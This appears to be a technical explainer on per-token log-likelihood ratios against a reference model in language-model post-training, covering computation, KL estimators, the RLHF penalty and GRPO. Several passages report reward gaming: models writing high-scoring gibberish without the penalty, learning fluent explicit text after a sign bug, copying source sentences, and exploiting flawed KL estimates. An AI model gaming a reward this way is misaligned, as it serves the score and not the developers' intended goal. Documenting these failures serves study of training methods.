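# Per-token log-likelihood ratios against a reference model in language-model training

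## What the log-likelihood ratio is and how it is computed

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark, and at each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The log-likelihood of the token that came next is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. People who train language models often compute a token's log-likelihood under both the model they are training and a second model, the reference model. The log-ratio is the first value minus the second.

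Most methods for training a model further after its first training on raw text use this log-ratio. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from scores that stand in for human judgement, uses it to penalise drift from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, treats it as a reward. Distillation uses it to make a small model more like a larger one, and other methods use it to assign credit to single steps of an answer or to choose which tokens of a corpus to train on. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert traces the penalty back to 2017 work on text generation, before large language models existed. The number is the same in all these methods up to sign and scale, but the methods differ in where the text comes from, which model is the reference, and how the number enters the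 gradient. Those differences determine whether "reward" is a fair name for it.

### One token and one response

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ of the response, and $y_{<t}$ the response tokens before it. Let $\pi$ be the trained model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The log-ratio of the token is

$$\ell_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

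With natural logarithms, a value of 0.69 means that the trained model gives the token twice the probability the reference model does, and −0.69 means half. Zero means that both models give the token the same probability. Their probabilities for every other token at that position may still differ, because the log-ratio depends only on the probabilities of the token that occurred.

A model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the ones before. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the log-ratios add up too:

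$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t.$$

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses the same identity but defines its ratio $r_t$ as the reference model's probability divided by the trained model's, so each $\log r_t$ has a minus sign in front of it. Tiny per-token differences matter because they add up over a response. A response of 1,000 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.01 has a total of 10, which makes it about 22,000 times as probable under the trained model as under the reference, although the two models look the same at almost any single position.

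### From a text to a number

The computation starts with an existing text, which may come from the trained model, a dataset, or a third model. The code is the same in each case. This is convenient but also leads to mistakes, because the meaning of the average log-likelihood ratio depends on where the text came from.

Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, of the same course, sets out the steps. The program concatenates prompt and response into one list of token ids (the integers that stand for tokens) and runs a model over the whole list in a single forward pass. The model returns a row of raw scores, called logits, for each position, with one score per vocabulary item. The scores at position $t$ are predictions for the token at $t+1$, so the program drops the last row of scores and the first token id to line the two up. Log-softmax then turns each row into log-probabilities, by subtracting from every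 score the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials. From each row the program picks out one entry, the one belonging to the token that occurred. It does all this for both models and subtracts. In PyTorch, the usual software library, the whole thing is short:

```python
def token_scores(net, ids):
    rows = net(ids).logits[:, :-1].float()
    rows = rows.log_softmax(-1)
    return rows.gather(-1, ids[:, 1:, None])[..., 0]

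ell = token_scores(trained, ids) - token_scores(reference, ids)
ell = ell * is_response[:, 1:]
```

The last line applies the mask, which sets the log-ratio to zero on the prompt, which the model did not write, and on padding, the filler that brings texts to a common length. The mask has to shift by one position together with the tokens. Lambert lists two masking errors, including prompt tokens in the loss and including padding, among the bugs with which training continues but the model learns the wrong thing. Staying in logarithms throughout also avoids underflow, since the product of a thousand small probabilities is too small for the computer to represent.

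The reference model is usually frozen, so its log-likelihoods for a given text never change, and the training program can compute them once, when it first gets the text, and store them. The log-likelihoods of the model being trained change with each update, so the program has to recompute them at every step. Most of the method's overhead comes from the second model. Lambert estimates that a reference copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 GB of memory at 16-bit precision.

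### What has to match

The log-likelihood ratio compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same token after the same earlier tokens. If anything other than the model differs between the two evaluations, that difference also affects the log-ratio, and the value alone is not enough to distinguish it from a real disagreement between the models.

Both models must score the same tokens, which depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the two models have different vocabularies, id 512 may be a comma in one and a syllable in the other, so the lookup returns the probability of an unrelated token. Even when the vocabularies match, the tokens can change when they are converted to text and back. A sampler emits tokens, the software joins them into a string, and the trainer cuts the string up again, perhaps in different places: "reading" can be one token or "read"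 plus "ing". *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, describes this problem and fixes it by returning the exact token ids along with the text. Without those ids, both models may score a sequence that the trained model never sampled and possibly would hardly ever produce.

The risk of a token mismatch grows when a model works over several turns and calls tools, because software parses and rebuilds the conversation between turns. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes a typical training loop that parses the model's answer to find a tool call, then re-tokenizes the updated conversation. This usually produces the same tokens, but not always, and the mismatches cause occasional unexplained spikes in the loss. Chat templates, which use fixed formatting and speaker markers to turn a list of messages into the single string a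 model reads, can also change the tokens. According to LMSYS (2026), templates trim whitespace, handle escape characters and repack the model's reasoning at the level of strings, so the token ids for a message can depend on when the software renders it and what text surrounds it. Re-rendering can also erase reasoning that the model sampled earlier, in which case the log-likelihoods of all later tokens are computed from a different prefix than the one the model sampled them from.

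A sampler divides the logits by a temperature before the softmax, and temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, it gives them 0.907, 0.074 and 0.019. Scoring the "trained" side at 0.5 and the "reference" side at 1 would therefore produce log-ratios of 0.26, −0.99 and −1.69, even if both sides were the same model. Top-p sampling, which discards the unlikely tail of the distribution and rescales the rest, has a similar effect. As *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the probability a sampler reports may then differ from the one it used to draw the token, and the fix is to report the distribution it actually sampled from.

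Finally, two programs can compute different token probabilities for the same model. Training systems commonly generate text with a fast inference engine such as vLLM and compute gradients with separate software such as FSDP. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the gap between them to differences in low-level code, in the order of additions and in numerical precision. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports significantly different token probabilities at identical weights, and Yao, Liu and colleagues found tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) defines the gap for each token as the training software's log-likelihood minus the engine's, and includes cases in which the two programs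 give the highest probability to different tokens. Taking the trained model's log-likelihoods from the engine and the reference model's from the training software subtracts this gap from every log-ratio.

A quick test can detect most of these faults. When the reference is a copy of the starting model, the two models are identical before the first update, so every log-ratio should be zero up to rounding. If any are not, the pipeline is computing the two models' log-probabilities differently.

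### Averages, and who wrote the text

A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show how the log-ratio behaves. Suppose that after some prefix the two models give these probabilities:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Log-ratio | 0.336 | −0.405 | −0.693 |

Two of the three log-ratios are negative, but the trained model samples A 70% of the time, so the average over its own samples is 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.2 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.085. This average is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(trained ‖ reference), which is never negative. To see why, let $u$ be the reference probability divided by the trained probability, so that $\log u$ is the log-ratio with its sign flipped. Under the trained model, $u$ averages 1, because the trained probabilities cancel and the reference probabilities sum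 to 1. Since $\log u$ is at most $u - 1$, it averages at most zero, so the log-ratio averages at least zero. The reverse KL is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The same holds for whole responses. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) write the divergence between two models over sequences as the expected sum of their divergences at each token. Nobody can compute it exactly, because the number of possible sequences is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length. Trainers estimate it from samples instead, and a sample average can be negative even though the divergence cannot. In the three-token example, the average of two independent draws from the trained model is negative unless both are A, so it is negative 51 per cent of the time. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler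 Divergence Between Language Models* that this plain estimate is right on average but has high variance and is sometimes negative. Practitioners call it K1, and two substitutes, K2 and K3, are never negative.

If the reference model writes the text instead, it produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the average log-ratio is −0.092. With the sign reversed, this is the forward KL, KL(reference ‖ trained), which is close to the reverse KL in this example. (Tang and Munos call this direction "reverse", so their terms are the opposite of those used here.) The two quantities differ much more when the trained model almost stops producing a token. If the trained model's probabilities become 0.75, 0.249 and 0.001, the reverse KL is 0.252 and the forward KL is 0.913. The large negative log-ratio of C barely affects the reverse KL, because the trained model almost never writes C,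 but it greatly increases the forward KL, because the reference model writes C one time in five. Minimising the forward KL therefore forces a model to cover everything that the reference model does, while minimising the reverse KL mainly keeps it from writing what the reference model would not.

If the text comes from neither model, the average log-ratio is not a divergence between them. It is −0.254 for a source that picks the three tokens with equal probability, and 0.336 for a source that writes only A. According to the PyTorch documentation for *k3_kl_token_estimate*, a function that computes K3 per token, the estimate is unbiased only on tokens that come from the model whose log-likelihoods the user passes in as the sampler's. On any other tokens it is still non-negative, but it estimates neither KL. The function subtracts the sampler's log-likelihood from the target's, so with the trained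 model as the sampler, the difference is the log-ratio with its sign flipped. Stale samples cause a milder form of the same problem as soon as an update moves the trained model away from the copy that wrote the text.

### How a number becomes an update

In most uses, the log-ratio affects the weights through a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method that improves a model using its own samples. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and a reward is a score for one step. In language-model training, the task score usually arrives once, after the last token. The return at a step is the sum of the rewards from that step on. Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF normally omits the discount that other fields use to shrink later rewards.

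Calculus offers no direct way to improve the expected reward, because sampling a token is not a differentiable operation. The way round is an identity: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Apply it to the expected reward, and the gradient becomes an average over samples,

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t} w_t \, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

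where $J$ is the expected reward and the weight $w_t$ can be the total reward of the response. Each token's gradient is the direction in weight space that makes this token more probable. A positive weight moves the model that way, a negative one moves it back. The reward function needs no derivative, since its value enters only as a multiplier.

There is some freedom in choosing the weight because the gradient of log-probability averages to zero under the model's own samples. Much of the later argument depends on this fact. Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the model's parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and by the identity above that gradient is the average of $\nabla \log \pi$. *Part 3* of OpenAI's introduction to deep reinforcement learning calls this the expected grad-log-prob lemma. In the three-token model, raising the log-probability of A pushes the logits of A, B and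 C by 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. For B the pushes are −0.7, 0.8 and −0.1, and for C they are −0.7, −0.2 and 0.9. When these are weighted by how often the model writes each token, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the total for each logit is zero.

So a reward that is the same for all tokens adds nothing to the expected gradient. For the same reason, a trainer can drop the rewards that came before a token from that token's weight, which leaves the return, and can subtract from the return any baseline that does not depend on that token. Stanford's course notes *Policy Gradients* allow the baseline to depend on the state, the time step or the earlier trajectory, but never on the sampled action. The difference estimates the advantage, or how much better this step is than the average step from the same state. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient. A common choice for language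 models is to sample several answers to one prompt and use the mean reward of the others as each answer's baseline. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, each correct one has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of 2/3, and each wrong one has a baseline of 2/3 and an advantage of −2/3.

The pushes average to zero because the samples come from the model itself. If the reference model generates the tokens instead, the pushes average to −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which is the reference distribution minus the trained one. Raising the probability of text from another source with a constant weight therefore pulls the model towards that source. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and Lambert shows in the tenth lecture that its loss equals the forward KL from the data up to a constant.

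Suppose the only reward for a token is its negated log-ratio. This reward averages −0.085 over the trained model's samples. With that average as the baseline, the advantages of A, B and C are −0.251, 0.491 and 0.778, and the average push on their logits is −0.176, 0.098 and 0.078. The probability of A falls and the probabilities of B and C rise, so the trained model moves back towards the reference.

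For this to work, the program has to treat the log-ratio as a constant. The log-ratio contains the trained model's log-likelihood, and automatic differentiation, which computes the gradients, will by default differentiate everything that depends on the weights. A stop-gradient (`detach` in PyTorch) prevents this. Without one, the result can be quite different. The reference model is frozen, so the derivative of the log-ratio by itself is just $\nabla \log \pi$, which averages to zero over the model's own samples. Differentiating the log-ratio on those samples therefore adds only noise, whereas using it as a multiplier steers the model.

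Policy-gradient code minimises a loss, the negated product of weights and log-likelihoods, but OpenAI stresses that this loss does not measure performance. Its gradient is correct at the current model parameters on fresh samples. After one update, those samples no longer give the correct gradient. A falling loss is therefore no evidence that the model has improved, although people used to supervised learning may read it that way.

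### What the reference model can be

In RLHF, the reference is normally a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and the log-ratio measures how far training has moved each token's probability. In distillation, the reference is a teacher, often a larger model, so a negative log-ratio means the teacher gave the token a higher probability than the student did. A trainer can also use one model in both roles with different prompts, for instance with and without a worked solution. The earlier response tokens are the same in both cases, so the log-ratio measures the effect of the extra context. For choosing pretraining tokens, the reference is a separate model used as a baseline on existing text.

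The distribution of a dataset can take the place of the reference model, as it does in supervised fine-tuning. The probability of a sentence under that distribution is unknown, so only the trained model's term in the log-ratio can be computed. That term is enough to compute the gradient, because the other term does not depend on the trained model's weights.

A training run can compute the log-ratio without training on it. Lambert shows curves from a run on the open model OLMo-2-7B in which the penalty coefficient is zero. The training software still logs the divergence from the reference, because a very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model.

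### The other ratio in PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the early work in RLHF, uses a second ratio that is easy to confuse with the one against the reference model. Generating text takes a lot of compute, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples. After the first step, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the batch. To correct for this, PPO multiplies each token's advantage by an importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older copy that produced the samples. PPO clips this ratio to a band around 1, typically within 0.1 or 0.2, so that a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the direction of its advantage.

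PPO's importance ratio and the ratio to the reference model use the same arithmetic, and in code both begin as a difference of stored log-likelihoods. The importance ratio compares the current model with the copy that sampled the batch, which the trainer replaces after every batch, whereas the reference model may stay fixed for the entire run. Suppose the current model gives token A a probability of 0.7, the copy that sampled it gave 0.68, and the reference gives 0.5. The importance ratio is 1.03, well inside PPO's clipping band. The ratio to the reference is 1.4, but PPO's clipping doesn't limit that ratio. If a trainer takes only one step per batch, the importance ratio is exactly 1 at every token, so clipping never takes effect, however far the model has moved from its reference.

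Using separate programs for generation and training introduces another ratio. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes PPO's ratio, which it calls the update ratio, from a mismatch ratio between the probabilities that the training software and the inference engine compute with the same old weights. The update ratio grows as the weights change. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* reports that the mismatch stays roughly constant during training.

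In the 2026 recipes for training agents that Lambert surveys, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, developers have removed the penalty on divergence from a reference model. They instead limit drift from the distribution that generated the samples, by masking the gradient of tokens whose probabilities under the sampler and the trained model differ too much. Long tool-using conversations and asynchronous sampling make that drift the more pressing problem. A report that such a model was trained "without a KL penalty" therefore means that training no longer compares it with the reference model, though it may well still compare it with the sampler.

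## The ratio as a penalty inside the reward in RLHF

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave the penalty that these newer recipes leave out its usual form. The team, at OpenAI, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks: continuing a passage from a book in a positive tone, continuing it with vivid physical description, and summarising either Reddit posts or news articles. Labellers read four candidate texts at a time and picked the best. From these choices the team trained a reward model, a network that gives a finished response a single score $r(x,y)$. They then used PPO to train the language model on that score minus a penalty:

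$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Since the log-ratio of a response is the sum over its tokens, a program can charge the penalty token by token. Every token gets a reward of $-\beta \ell_t$, and the last token also gets the score. Suppose a response of four tokens scores 1.2 and β is 0.1:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
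| Log-ratio | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Reward | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.05 | 1.19 |
| Return | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.19 |

The return of the first token is the whole penalised reward $R$. OpenAI later applied the approach to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT. There, OpenAI also put the log-ratio of the whole response into the reward, as Zhang and Ba (2026) note in *EMA Policy Gradient*.

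Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the model's outputs varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In the two style tasks, labellers judged only the style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent. Without it, the model produced high-scoring gibberish such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

The penalty keeps text fluent whatever the score rewards. A coding error once reversed the sign of the score while the penalty still pulled the model towards natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, fluently, even when the prompt was innocent. The summarisation models are a milder case. They copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent on news articles, and labellers preferred their summaries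 to human-written ones. The team suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy.

### Holding the divergence at a target

The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. Ziegler and colleagues normalised theirs to a variance of 1 over samples from the reference model, and used a fixed β of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. But runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different values of the reverse KL, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments the team therefore set a target $D^*$ for the divergence and let β vary with the measured value $D_t$:

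$$\beta_{t+1} = (1 + 0.1\, e_t)\,\beta_t, \quad \text{where } e_t = \frac{D_t}{D^*} - 1, \text{ clipped to } [-0.2,\ 0.2].$$

The error $e_t$ is the relative distance from the target, clipped to ±20 per cent, so one update changes β by at most 2 per cent. If the target is 6 and the measured divergence is 9, the error of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2 and β grows by 2 per cent. If the divergence stayed that high, β would double after about 35 updates. At a divergence of 5.7, β shrinks by half a per cent. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for positive text (a nat is the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms). The continuations were 24 tokens long, so these targets correspond to average log-ratios of about 0.25 and 0.42 per token.

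PyTorch still offers such a controller in *AdaptiveKLController*, but practitioners have mostly returned to a small constant coefficient. Lambert reports that TRL, Hugging Face's training library, dropped its version in a rewrite, and that the open-instruct library uses a fixed 0.05. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives 0.001 in a configuration that follows the DeepSeek-R1 paper. Both of these fixed penalties are in the loss, not the reward.

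### The policy that maximises the penalised reward

The objective is the expected score minus β times the reverse KL. Its exact maximum follows from collecting the terms into a single divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*),$$

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

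Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the trained model, and a KL divergence is zero only between identical distributions, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. DPO starts by solving this formula for $r$.

Suppose each response is a single token, and the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. C scores 1 and the others score 0. When β is 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.372, 0.223 and 0.405. A and B stay in a proportion of five to three because their scores are equal. When β is 0.1, the optimal probability of C is 0.9998. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its score.

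Ziegler and colleagues checked how close training comes to this optimum. They replaced the labellers with a sentiment classifier, so that the true reward was known, and estimated the best attainable reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million training continuations, the number in their main experiments, the models' reward was still well below the estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap.

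### A score that moves during training

An ordinary reward depends only on the text, but the penalised reward also depends on the weights of the model in training, which is why *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) writes it with the model's parameters as a subscript. In the three-token example with β at 1, all log-ratios are zero at the start, so the penalised rewards of A, B and C are 0, 0 and 1. At the optimum, C gets 1 − log(0.405/0.2) = 0.295, A gets 0 − log(0.372/0.5) = 0.295, and B also gets 0.295. C's penalised reward has fallen by about 0.7 only because the model now writes C more often, since the texts and the reward model's scores have not changed.

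When training is finished, every text for a prompt $x$ has the same penalised reward, $\beta \log Z(x)$, so no token has an advantage and the expected update is zero. With an ordinary reward, the best text would still score highest. A fall in the penalised reward can mean either worse text or a larger departure from the reference, which makes a plot of it hard to interpret. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* recommends watching both the mean reward and the divergence, and keeping the divergence between 0 and 10.

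### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that a reward that depends on the policy is a sign that RL is the wrong framework. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by the likelihood of the evidence and renormalises, and the formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ takes the place of the likelihood, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Training is then variational inference, which searches the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior in reverse KL. Up to scale, the objective is the evidence lower bound.

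Korbak and colleagues credit the divergence with the success of RLHF, for two reasons. First, without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or spreads it over several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and point out that a perfect reward function and perfect exploration would not prevent it. Second, minimising a divergence works without reinforcement learning. They cite Generative Distributional Control, which minimises the forward KL to a target distribution and gets comparable results, though it is not equivalent to reinforcement learning.

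The equivalence is algebraically exact, so no experiment on the penalised objective can distinguish the two readings. The Bayesian reading is useful because it separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. For example, a developer could define the target as the reference model with all swearing removed, then sample from it without training by discarding drafts that contain swearing. The paper concedes that this reading does not explain why, in experiments by Bai and colleagues, the expected reward grew almost linearly with the square root of the divergence, and that it gives little help in choosing β. In the comments on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a post on the Alignment Forum, one reader doubts that the argument applies to models that query a search engine or talk with a person, because the result then also depends on the responses they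 receive. The premise that training degenerates without a penalty also looks weaker than it did in 2022, now that developers train working models with β at zero.

### The gradient of the whole-response divergence

The usual derivation of the policy gradient treats the reward of a text as a fixed number. The penalty changes with the weights, so it needs a derivation of its own. Let $L(y)$ be the log-ratio of the whole response. The reverse KL is the average of $L(y)$ over the trained model's samples, and the weights affect both the samples and $L$. By the product rule,

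$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[L(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[L(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla L(y)\big].$$

The last term, the derivative through the log-ratio, is the one that averages to zero over the model's own samples.

In the first term, both factors are sums over tokens. Multiplying them out gives one product $\ell_s \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for each pair of positions $s$ and $t$. If $s$ comes before $t$, the value of $\ell_s$ is already settled when the model samples token $t$. It acts as a constant, and a constant times $\nabla \log \pi$ again averages to zero. As Tang and Munos observe, this removes almost half of the products, and with them some of the noise. What remains is

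$$\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(\sum_{s=t}^{T} \ell_s\Big) \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

Each token's log-probability gradient is weighted by the sum of the log-ratios from that token on. A policy gradient computes the same sum, times −β, when each token has a reward of $-\beta \ell_t$. In the four-token table, the third token's weight is its return, 1.2 − 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 1.14. Adding $-\beta \ell_t$ to the reward with a stop-gradient therefore gives the exact gradient of the penalised objective on average, as long as the samples come from the current model. The stop-gradient discards only a derivative that averages to zero. Shah and colleagues show that if K3 replaces the plain log-ratio in the reward, the discarded derivative does not average to zero and the gradient is biased.

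### Charging each token only its own log-ratio

Some programs weight each token by $\ell_t$ alone and leave out the later log-ratios. Tang and Munos call the result a partial gradient because it ignores how each token affects the tokens after it.

In an example with two-token responses and a β of 0.5, the reference model begins with A or B with equal probability. After B, the response always scores 1. After A, the reference writes C 10 per cent of the time, for a score of 2, and otherwise D, for a score of 0. By the formula for the optimal policy, the trained model should begin with A 46 per cent of the time, and after A it should write C 86 per cent of the time. Its average score after A is then 1.72, but because the reference rarely writes C, the penalty at the second step averages 0.79. The value of A after this penalty is therefore 0.93, slightly less than the value of 1 for B.

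If each token is penalized only for its own log-ratio, the second step is unchanged, because no tokens follow the last one. But the weight of the first token now includes the 1.72 and leaves out the 0.79. After training, the model begins with A 81 per cent of the time. It is still penalized for departing from the reference after it has written A, but that penalty does not discourage the beginnings that lead to such departures.

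Zhang and Ba accept this derivation but still recommend the token-only penalty for reasoning models and agents. They argue that responses in these settings are long and rewards reliable, and they report that penalizing tokens for future divergence did not help. A plausible reason is that in a 10,000-token answer, the sum of log-ratios at an early token includes thousands of terms that have little to do with that token, and their noise may outweigh the bias that the sum removes. The paper's main results do not show which version is better, because they are gains over GRPO, which already uses a token-only penalty.

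### When the average turns negative

The expected log-ratio over the trained model's own samples cannot be negative, though the values for single tokens and the averages over small batches often are. If the average stays below zero over many batches, either the samples do not come from the distribution being scored, or the program scores the two models differently. Hugging Face describes two sampler settings that can cause this. Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens, and a minimum length blocks the end-of-text token until the response is long enough.

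Suppose the trained model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and the reference gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The reverse KL is 0.020, but top-$k$ sampling with $k$ = 1 always picks A, whose log-ratio is −0.223. Subtracting this negative penalty increases the reward. If 100 tokens in a row looked like this, a β of 0.1 would add 2.2 to the response's reward, more than two standard deviations of the normalised scores in Ziegler and colleagues' design. The return at earlier tokens includes this bonus, so training favours openings after which the trained model spreads its probability more widely than the reference does, whether or not the text is good. Hugging Face warns that such a flaw may be much easier for a model to exploit than the real reward.

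A minimum length opens the same loophole when the trained model gives the blocked end-of-text token more probability than the reference does. The other tokens then have less probability in total than under the reference, and since one of them is always sampled, the log-ratios tend to be negative. A very low end-token probability, which is the case the FAQ describes, would instead make the other log-ratios positive. The FAQ recommends sampling from the full distribution, with no top-k or top-p cut-off and no minimum length. Ziegler and colleagues wanted samples at a temperature below 1, so they divided the initial model's logits by that temperature before training began. Ordinary sampling from the modified model then gave the sharper text they wanted, and the log-probabilities were computed from the same distribution as the samples.

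### Runs with β set to zero

Lambert shows an OLMo-2 run without the penalty, in which the log-ratio only measures drift. The task reward climbs over about a million episodes while the divergence rises and then fluctuates, a pattern he calls healthy. Runs without the penalty mostly use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. Lambert considers these much harder to over-optimise than a learned reward model, so one of the original reasons for the penalty matters less. He and his colleagues tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on zero.

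On a code-reasoning task, Shah and colleagues also got their best results with no penalty. But when they trained asynchronously, on samples from copies of the model several updates old, runs without a penalty became unstable, and a penalty with β = 0.005 stabilised them. The case for setting β to zero therefore depends on how recent the samples are as well as on the reward.

If the logged value is a sum over the response, it grows with the response's length, so a rising curve may only mean longer answers. The value also measures drift from the start of training only if the reference stays fixed. Zhang and Ba replace the frozen reference with a running average of the trained model's own weights, so the log-ratio reflects recent change. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the forward KL from the original model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation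 in how much a model forgot of its earlier abilities. The forward KL is an average over text from the original model. Training runs usually log the reverse KL instead, because the trained model's samples are already available, so developers who use the logged value to predict forgetting are usually relying on a different measure from the one in that result.

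## The ratio as a loss term in GRPO, and which estimator gives the right gradient

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) moves the penalty out of the reward and into the loss. The Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced the algorithm in 2024 with its DeepSeekMath model and used it again for DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers and scores them. An answer's advantage $A_i$ is its score minus the group's mean, usually divided by the group's standard deviation, so four answers that score 1, 0, 0 and 1 have advantages of 1, −1, −1 and 1. Every token of an answer gets the same advantage. PPO usually trains a second network to predict returns, which the group mean makes unnecessary. The loss is

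$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{K3}_{i,t}\Big],$$

where $T_i$ is the length of answer $i$ and $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's importance ratio between the current model and the copy that sampled the answers. K3 is an estimate of the reverse KL from the reference model, computed from the sampled token alone. Automatic differentiation runs through it, with no stop-gradient.

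Keeping the penalty out of the reward also keeps it out of the normalisation. If the penalty were part of the reward and all four answers were correct, their rewards would differ only in their penalties. Dividing by the standard deviation would then scale up these small differences to about the size of the gap between a right and a wrong answer.

The choice of K3 has a weaker justification. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, trace the choice to an informal note by John Schulman that recommends K3 as an unbiased, low-variance estimate of the divergence. They object that a loss affects the model only through its gradient, and an estimate with the right average value can have the wrong average gradient.

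### Three estimates of one divergence

Let $r_t = e^{-\ell_t}$ be the reference model's probability for a token divided by the trained model's (a ratio, not a reward). The three estimators are

$$\mathrm{K1}_t = \ell_t = -\log r_t, \qquad \mathrm{K2}_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_t^{\,2}, \qquad \mathrm{K3}_t = r_t - 1 - \log r_t.$$

K1 is the plain log-ratio. K3 adds $r_t - 1$, which averages to zero over the trained model's samples and so leaves the mean unchanged. In the three-token example, where the trained model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the reference gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the values are:

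| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.336 | −0.405 | −0.693 | 0.085 | 0.39 |
| K2 | 0.057 | 0.082 | 0.240 | 0.080 | 0.05 |
| K3 | 0.051 | 0.095 | 0.307 | 0.085 | 0.08 |

K1 and K3 average to the true divergence, 0.085, and K2 averages slightly less. K3 also varies only a fifth as much as K1, so it looks like the best of the three for logging a divergence.

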